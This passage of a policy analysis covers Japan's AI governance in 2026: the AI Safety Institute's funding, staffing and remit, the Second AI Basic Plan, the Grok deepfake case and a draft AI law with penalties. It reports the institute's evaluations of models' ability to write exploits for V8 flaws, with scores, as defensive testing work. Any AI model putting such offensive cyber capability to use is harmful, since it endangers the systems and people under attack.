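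The party's last major request was that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, share oversight of J-AISI and help fund it through a regular grant. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the host agency, so this requires a change in the law. In April the Cabinet Office still listed the change as something to examine that spring.

### The money

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget gave J-AISI ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the previous year's supplementary sum. This is roughly 44% of the £100 million (about ¥20 billion by the Cabinet Office's conversion) that the British institute started with. Neither figure is an annual running cost. A supplementary budget can pay for computers and contracts but is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, so the party's request for a regular grant matters as much as the ¥8.8 billion.

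Much of the work will also go to outside firms. Under the economy ministry's *Promoting the Drastic Strengthening of the AI Safety Institute* (2026), money passes from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to J-AISI's host agency, and finally to contractors. The ministry promises a guide to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a tool for assessing their risks, three datasets, an evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. Contracting out these useful products does little to fix the weakness the Cabinet Office identified unless J-AISI's own staff learn enough to run and improve them.

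An institute's budget and staff don't fully determine what it can do. The Cabinet Office's table lists the American centre with about 30 staff and a budget of $10 million in 2024, less than a fifth of J-AISI's new funding. Yet the American centre had the agreements on early testing that J-AISI lacked, probably because the leading developers are American and have strong reasons to cooperate with their own government.

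### The April 2026 design

The Cabinet Office's plan divides J-AISI's work into four activities. The first is to make what officials call a "ruler" for measuring AI, meaning guidelines, benchmarks and eventually certification. J-AISI had so far written general guides, but it would now cover AI agents, robots and particular industries, and work with a national research institute on international standards.

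The second activity is to evaluate AI models directly. J-AISI would build a testing environment with its partners and use it to check whether advanced models could help someone do serious harm. The roadmap's subjects for evaluation include deepfakes, copyright infringement and the making of chemical and biological weapons.

The third is to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including incidents abroad that existing reporting channels miss. J-AISI would share the findings with security agencies and give technical help with investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. The fourth is to work internationally by sharing methods with other institutes, training officials from developing countries and leading responses to AI systems that worry several governments.

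Officials say Japan's approach takes the best of three foreign ones. The British and American governments build their own ability to test AI so that new capabilities do not surprise them. The European Union relies on law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on open-source tools and researchers to put safety into practice. In Japan, companies and the state would write benchmarks together, the state would be able to test models against them, and J-AISI would give technical advice on guidelines or binding laws where needed.

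The part borrowed from Singapore is the furthest along. At an event in May 2026 that drew nearly 500 people, J-AISI presented JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight groups cover bias, harmful conversations, disinformation, particular fields of use, attempts to bypass safeguards, data leaks, agents and security. Companies know how their industries use AI, but they also benefit from tests their products can pass, so J-AISI needs enough expertise to challenge them. The European part is the least developed, because J-AISI can advise on binding rules but has few to help enforce, whereas the EU can fine companies that break its rules.

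The two parts of J-AISI's aim are also in tension. Officials define the aim as having the knowledge needed for trustworthy AI and making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Murakami (2026) presented the same aim in *JAI-Trust* in May. Good testing can help adoption by showing buyers which products are safe, but a test that finds a popular product dangerous would slow adoption. The institute will be more credible if it publishes such results too.

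Members of the government's working group argued that J-AISI should set priorities to match its resources and timetable. With 31 people, it would have about eight for each of the four activities, before counting administrators and part-time staff.

### The duties added in July 2026

In the Second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office widened J-AISI's task again. J-AISI is to evaluate the most capable AI models "proactively" to deter events that threaten national security. It is also to assess models' cyber abilities as part of a wider government defence package. The government wants J-AISI at the centre of efforts to trace how AI systems behave, test technical controls such as guardrails, and share information in a crisis. Ministries are to have a way to change their rules and operations in response to its findings.

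That last duty fills a gap, because an evaluation is of little use if nobody acts on it. Under the plan, J-AISI would also get more technical staff, but the passages on the institute give no number or date. They name the Cabinet Office as the lead ministry for strengthening the institute, but don't mention the legal change that would give the Office joint oversight.

### The position in late 2026

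The Cabinet Office's latest figure for J-AISI's staff is 31, given in April 2026. J-AISI's *About the AI Safety Institute* (2026), dated July, lists three deputy directors and three working groups but gives no headcount. It still places the institute in the same host agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. These documents do not show that J-AISI has reached 60 people or that the law has changed. The fiscal 2027 budget will be the next sign of whether the government will fund the expansion permanently.

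J-AISI has made its clearest progress in testing. In October it published two evaluations of how well AI models write code that exploits software flaws, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese Open Model GLM-5.3 More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Attack Score* (2026). The test used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. A program ran the code each model submitted, and the score depended on how much control the code gained, up to 16 points for running commands of the attacker's choice.

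On 2 October J-AISI reported that advanced attack abilities had spread only to a limited extent to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It then tested the newer GLM-5.3, which at first scored just 0.61. J-AISI found in the logs that the model had never called the scoring program in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, including whether the model received its own earlier reasoning, and repeated the test.

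| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The new result overturned the first report's conclusion within four weeks. It also shows that J-AISI can now do some of the testing that the Cabinet Office had said was beyond it. J-AISI set out the test's limits: V8 ran without a browser's other defences, the models may have seen these flaws in training, and each model normally had only one try at each task.

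All four models were already available, so J-AISI did not need special access. It was also slower than its American counterpart. CAISI (2026) finished a broader assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model on 16 June, while J-AISI's first report on it came out about 15 weeks after the release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so J-AISI was testing a strong open model but not a frontier one.

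International work has moved more slowly. On 8 and 9 October, 30 researchers and engineers from J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart met for the institutes' first joint technical workshop. They compared ways of testing models in different languages and cultures, and the South Korean side presented its work on attacks that use images or sound as well as text. Both countries depend on models built mainly elsewhere, so shared tests for Japanese and Korean make sense. But as Akinai reports, the institutes announced no signed agreement or next steps.

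### Testing without the power to compel

J-AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, but much of its work does not depend on that power. It can write guides and benchmarks without anyone's permission, and it can download open-weight models as soon as developers release them. These models matter because their makers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Testing a model after release cannot prevent this, but it can help companies decide which flaws to fix first. J-AISI proposed using its October results this way, but has not tested whether they improve companies' choices.

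Closed models are harder to examine. J-AISI can pay to use them, but customers usually see a model with its safeguards on, which can hide what it could do if someone bypassed them. J-AISI needs the developer's consent to examine the model without safeguards or before release. It also needs companies to disclose incidents that could embarrass them. The AI law gives the government little leverage, since companies that refuse to cooperate face no fine.

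Britain's experience shows that voluntary access can work. Its institute also has no legal power to demand access, but it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that this access has been under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill. Japan has less to offer in return, since developers can already get expert testing from a larger British team.

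J-AISI could instead rely on results from its partners, through a network of ten members that Britain has coordinated since November 2025. But a partner can share only what developers and its own government allow. The American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about its independence. Relying on partners would also make Japan depend on foreign governments for warnings about foreign AI, which is awkward for a country seeking AI sovereignty.

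A law requiring access would help most with companies that want to do business in Japan, and least with a foreign developer that could delay its release there. The government could get access sooner through procurement. Ikegai had suggested using procurement to reward compliance with the guidelines, and ministries could go further by asking companies that want to supply Gennai to let J-AISI test their models first. A contract covering up to 180,000 government users might persuade a developer to agree, provided J-AISI had enough skilled staff to finish the tests without delaying the release.

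## AI risks, the second AI Basic Plan and diplomacy in 2026

In January 2026, less than a month after the Cabinet adopted the First AI Basic Plan, the government had to test its voluntary rules on a large foreign company. People were using Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. On 16 January, Onoda announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements. Officials also sent the company written questions, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

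### What the government could do about Grok

X had not responded when Onoda spoke, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would examine every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. The government had also asked X to report how it would deal with the images, and might issue guidance under the AI law, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

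Article 16 let the government do little more than issue guidance, which X could have ignored without paying a fine. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, but Japan's AI law gives the government no explicit power to do the same. The government's leverage came from publicity, X's tens of millions of Japanese users and the threat of a stricter law. It is unclear whether X submitted its plan or whether the government issued formal guidance afterward.

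In 2025, before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed, officials carried out two studies of the kind Article 16 requires, which the Cabinet Office's *Studies Based on the AI Promotion Act* (2025) summarises. The first found that AI had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that non-profit groups were seeing more victims. The second found that a limited number of companies used AI in hiring, pay reviews and staffing, and that more were likely to. In both, officials promised to keep studying the matter and consider measures with other ministries. The government had therefore identified the danger of sexual deepfakes months before the Grok case, but it could still only make requests.

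The government took the same approach to copyright. In 2025 it asked OpenAI to improve its video generator Sora, which was producing videos that closely resembled Japanese anime. It then drafted a code asking AI companies to disclose information about their training data. A consultation that ended in January 2026 drew 2,161 comments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Main Opinions from the Public Consultation* (2026). Some respondents wanted a binding code, while others proposed legislation if enough companies ignored a voluntary one. The government kept it voluntary, and the public was sceptical, as Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*. One respondent hoped that companies would check these disclosures when choosing an AI supplier. If large customers did so, AI companies could have a reason to follow the code even without fines.

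### Why a second plan came so soon

The Second AI Basic Plan replaced the first after less than seven months, on a schedule Takaichi chose. In December she ordered a fuller version covering investment targets, regulatory reform, training, a data strategy and a roadmap for public and private investment. Five working groups met on these subjects in February and March, according to the Cabinet Office.

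Events then changed what the plan had to cover. AI agents were spreading, and the government wrote in the new plan that AI was turning from a tool for drafting documents into something that could make and carry out decisions for an organisation. One malfunction could set off others, and people might not know who was responsible. An agent could also find a weakness in a computer system, attack it and adjust the attack without human help. In April Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability. The Cabinet Office does not name Mythos in the plan, but refers repeatedly to the risks and uses of "highly capable frontier AI".

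The government published a draft of the plan in June and gave the public less than a week to comment, a period the Japan Association of New Economy again called too short. The Headquarters held its fifth meeting on 10 July, according to *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office, and the Cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July.

### Trying first

The plan adds a fourth principle, "trial, learning and iteration", to the three in the first plan. It calls for organisations to try AI without waiting for certainty or a precedent, then learn from the results. The idea came from a working group on rules and institutions. The group thought that officials could no longer expect to get a system right before launching it, and that they should treat some systems as a "perpetual beta" that they keep improving.

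One adviser added that the government should move carefully where AI could endanger people's lives, bodies or human rights. This limit is sensible because a wrong diagnosis may be harder to correct than a bad meeting summary. The adopted principle applies to "all entities" and omits this limit, although another principle calls for mitigating risk alongside innovation. Ministries will have to decide for themselves where trying first is too dangerous.

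For risks, the government promises "responsible agile governance", which combines three kinds of response:

- Institutional responses are laws and other rules that the government keeps reviewing as technology changes.
- Technical responses are controls built into AI systems, with standards and tests to check them.
- Organisational responses include tracking incidents, training staff and making clear who is responsible.

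For an agent that buys office supplies, for instance, the law might settle who pays for a mistaken order, a technical control might cap the agent's spending, and the company might name a manager to check its purchases. These measures depend on each other, because a manager can do little about an agent that spends the whole budget in a minute, and a spending cap does not settle who pays for a mistaken order under the cap.

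The Headquarters is to collect information on new technology, incidents and foreign policy, then encourage ministries to review their own rules. It can see problems that cut across ministries, and its advisers hoped it would also prevent two ministries from regulating the same thing. But the ministries' reviews are voluntary, so a ministry could still be slow to act. The government made a firmer commitment on the AI Promotion Act itself, promising to review it "proactively and continuously" and to carry out Article 16 studies faster.

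### Liability and young people

The first plan committed the government to examining who is liable when AI causes damage, with the economy ministry in the lead. The second plan puts the Cabinet Office in charge and has it assume that AI agents will become more advanced. Liability is harder to assign with agents because one company may build the model, another may sell the product, and a user may give the agent only a general goal.

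A new government panel took up the subject on 24 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Its questions include who is responsible for a contract that an AI agent makes, such as an order that exceeds the user's budget. Users might avoid agents if they always had to pay, but sellers might refuse to deal with agents if users could cancel any order they disliked. Making developers pay would encourage better controls, but developers cannot foresee every instruction. The panel scheduled a second meeting for 3 December and plans to set out its basic approach by the end of the year.

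The measures for young people are vaguer. The Children and Families Agency leads work on "necessary measures as appropriate", and the plan sets no age limits or duties for companies. Advisers had raised stronger concerns, saying that teenagers used AI more than any other generation but also feared it most, and that many saw it as a companion or romantic partner. They also warned of "AI shallow thinking", in which people accept a plausible answer and feel that they have thought enough. In response, the government promised research into psychological effects and time for learning offline. It also promised better advice for people harmed by AI, and guidelines on the unauthorised use of people's voices.

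### Project YATA-Shield

Project YATA-Shield is the government's package of defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Cabinet Secretariat leads the work, which involves 11 other ministries and agencies. They are to warn operators of critical infrastructure, train specialists and use advanced AI to search important government systems for weaknesses. They will try some measures in finance and a few other fields first, then extend them elsewhere. They will also urge software companies to find and fix flaws early, and J-AISI will assess the cyber abilities of AI models.

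AI models can help defenders as well as attackers find flaws, so searching early gives defenders a chance to repair a system before it is attacked. Repairs can still be slow at a hospital or power company that cannot easily switch its systems off. The plan includes research on AI that corrects flaws as well as finding them. It gives no budget for the project and no deadline for the inspections.

The project also depends on access to good models. In the plan, the government does not name the models it will use or report that Japan has obtained any with restricted access. It promises "further cooperation" with AI developers and foreign governments, which suggests that access was still at least partly under negotiation. Ministries could start with models already on sale, but an attacker with a stronger model might find flaws they had missed. This limits Japan's AI sovereignty in practice, because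 the country's defences may depend on who a foreign company allows to use its best model.

### Personal data without consent

On 7 April 2026, the Cabinet approved a bill to amend the privacy law, and the Diet had passed it as Act No. 56 by the time of the July plan. The amendment lifts the usual consent requirement for sharing personal data when the recipient uses it only for statistical work, including some AI development. The bill does not mention generative AI by name, but it affects how companies collect training data, adapt models and hire outside developers, according to *The Personal Information Protection Bill and Generative AI* (2026) by the law firm Miyake.

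The change could help Japan use its medical and industrial data. A hospital might struggle to contact thousands of former patients to ask for consent, and those who agreed might differ from the rest, which could make the model less accurate. But patients lose the chance to refuse. The word "statistical" fits some kinds of AI better than others. An average recovery time reveals little about any one patient, but a language model can sometimes repeat details from its training data.

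The main safeguards are the limit on how recipients may use the data and the penalties for breaking the obligations attached to the exemption. In July the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, still had to prepare detailed rules. These will be important because companies need to know which models qualify and patients need a way to discover misuse.

### A summit without a date, and the Paris meeting

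The July plan repeats Takaichi's call for an AI summit in Japan and puts the Cabinet Office in charge of it. In November, Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for digital affairs and AI strategy, was still speaking of an early summit, but the government had not announced a date. Japan had also planned a ministerial meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process for March 2026, but the July plan does not mention the meeting or any result from it. The plan does promise to expand the process and work more closely with Southeast Asian and developing countries.

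Takaichi gave her clearest message abroad on 9 November, at an international meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. She said Japan would review the AI law and related rules, Furukawa reported the next day in *AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Furukawa added that Japan would use J-AISI's expertise to work with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information.

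Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on the same day, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". Japan reportedly did not sign. Furukawa gave no reason in the remarks Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported, but opposition to stricter rules is unlikely to be the reason, because his government was already drafting some.

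### Removing rules that hinder AI

The government also looked for domestic rules to relax. Between 10 February and 10 March it asked the public which regulations hindered the use of AI and received 610 submissions, according to the Cabinet Office. Related reform proposals covered self-driving cars, AI that helps doctors read medical images, tests of walking robots on public roads, and the requirement that a licensed estate agent be present when a customer hears the terms of a property deal.

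In October the government opened a new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council under Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the council will produce interim conclusions, including principles for reform, by the end of 2026. The panel on liability is also considering to what extent AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. By early December the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan Plans Sweeping Legal Reforms for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

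The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, an existing advisory body, began its own discussions in November. They cover AI and self-driving vehicles, and the council aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* (2026). Many old rules assume that a person does the work, so they can block a useful system without making anyone safer. Other rules exist to prevent harmful mistakes. If AI takes over part of a doctor's or lawyer's job before the government decides who is liable, patients and clients may find it harder to get compensation.

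### The move towards binding duties

The review of the AI law moved faster. A seven-member working group led by George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, first met on 28 October. Four of its members (Ikegai, Naganuma, Atsushi Okada and Yosuke Okada) had taken part in the 2025 discussions of the guidelines, when nobody on the panel called for fines. Within a month the Cabinet Office had outlined a bill with penalties.

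The main argument for binding rules was that Article 16 applies too late. Members noted that it presupposes harm to people's rights, and asked whether the government could require reports when harm was only possible. Waiting for harm makes little sense if the danger is a chemical weapon or an attack on a power grid. Members also said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some cases but not in others, and that industry laws mostly cover the use of AI, not its development or testing.

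Other comments reflected fears that regulation would slow adoption. Companies might hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them, and Japanese firms would carry most of the burden if the government could not enforce it abroad. Some members did not want an AI law to deal with problems that privacy or industry laws could handle. On 11 November the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions of Japan, and from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the Cabinet Office had not published their statements by the following day.

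Officials tried to meet both concerns by limiting the new duties to specific dangers from the most capable AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover less capable systems and all other risks. The duties would fall first on companies that provide AI as a service, so a factory or hospital that only uses it would face few new obligations. An 18 November outline focused on AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also covered foreign providers and limited penalties to companies that disobey an order or fail to report, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

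The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November, according to a Jiji report published by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The figures for fines and prison terms, which come from Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026), are less certain than the rest.

| | Current AI law | Proposed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duties | Cooperate with government measures | Providers of advanced AI must act to prevent its misuse |
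| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Companies must report them |
| Government powers | Studies, guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders, reportedly with on-site inspections |
| Penalties | None | Reportedly fines of up to ¥100 million and up to a year in prison |

The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but it first has to define "advanced". The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, while California and some other American states set their threshold at 10²⁶. One member expected later models to need less computing power, in which case a fixed threshold would miss models that were just as dangerous. Testing what a model can do would solve this, but would add to J-AISI's work. Open-weight models whose developers are unknown pose a further problem, because the government would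 have no company to give orders to.

Enforcement abroad is another weak point. A fine of ¥100 million, or about $628,000, is small for a company like Google, so an order might work mainly by threatening its reputation and its business in Japan. A developer could also delay releasing a model there, which would slow adoption even though the bill is narrow. The bill does not appear to cover sexual images made with a tool like Grok, so the government might still have to rely on requests and guidance in a similar case.
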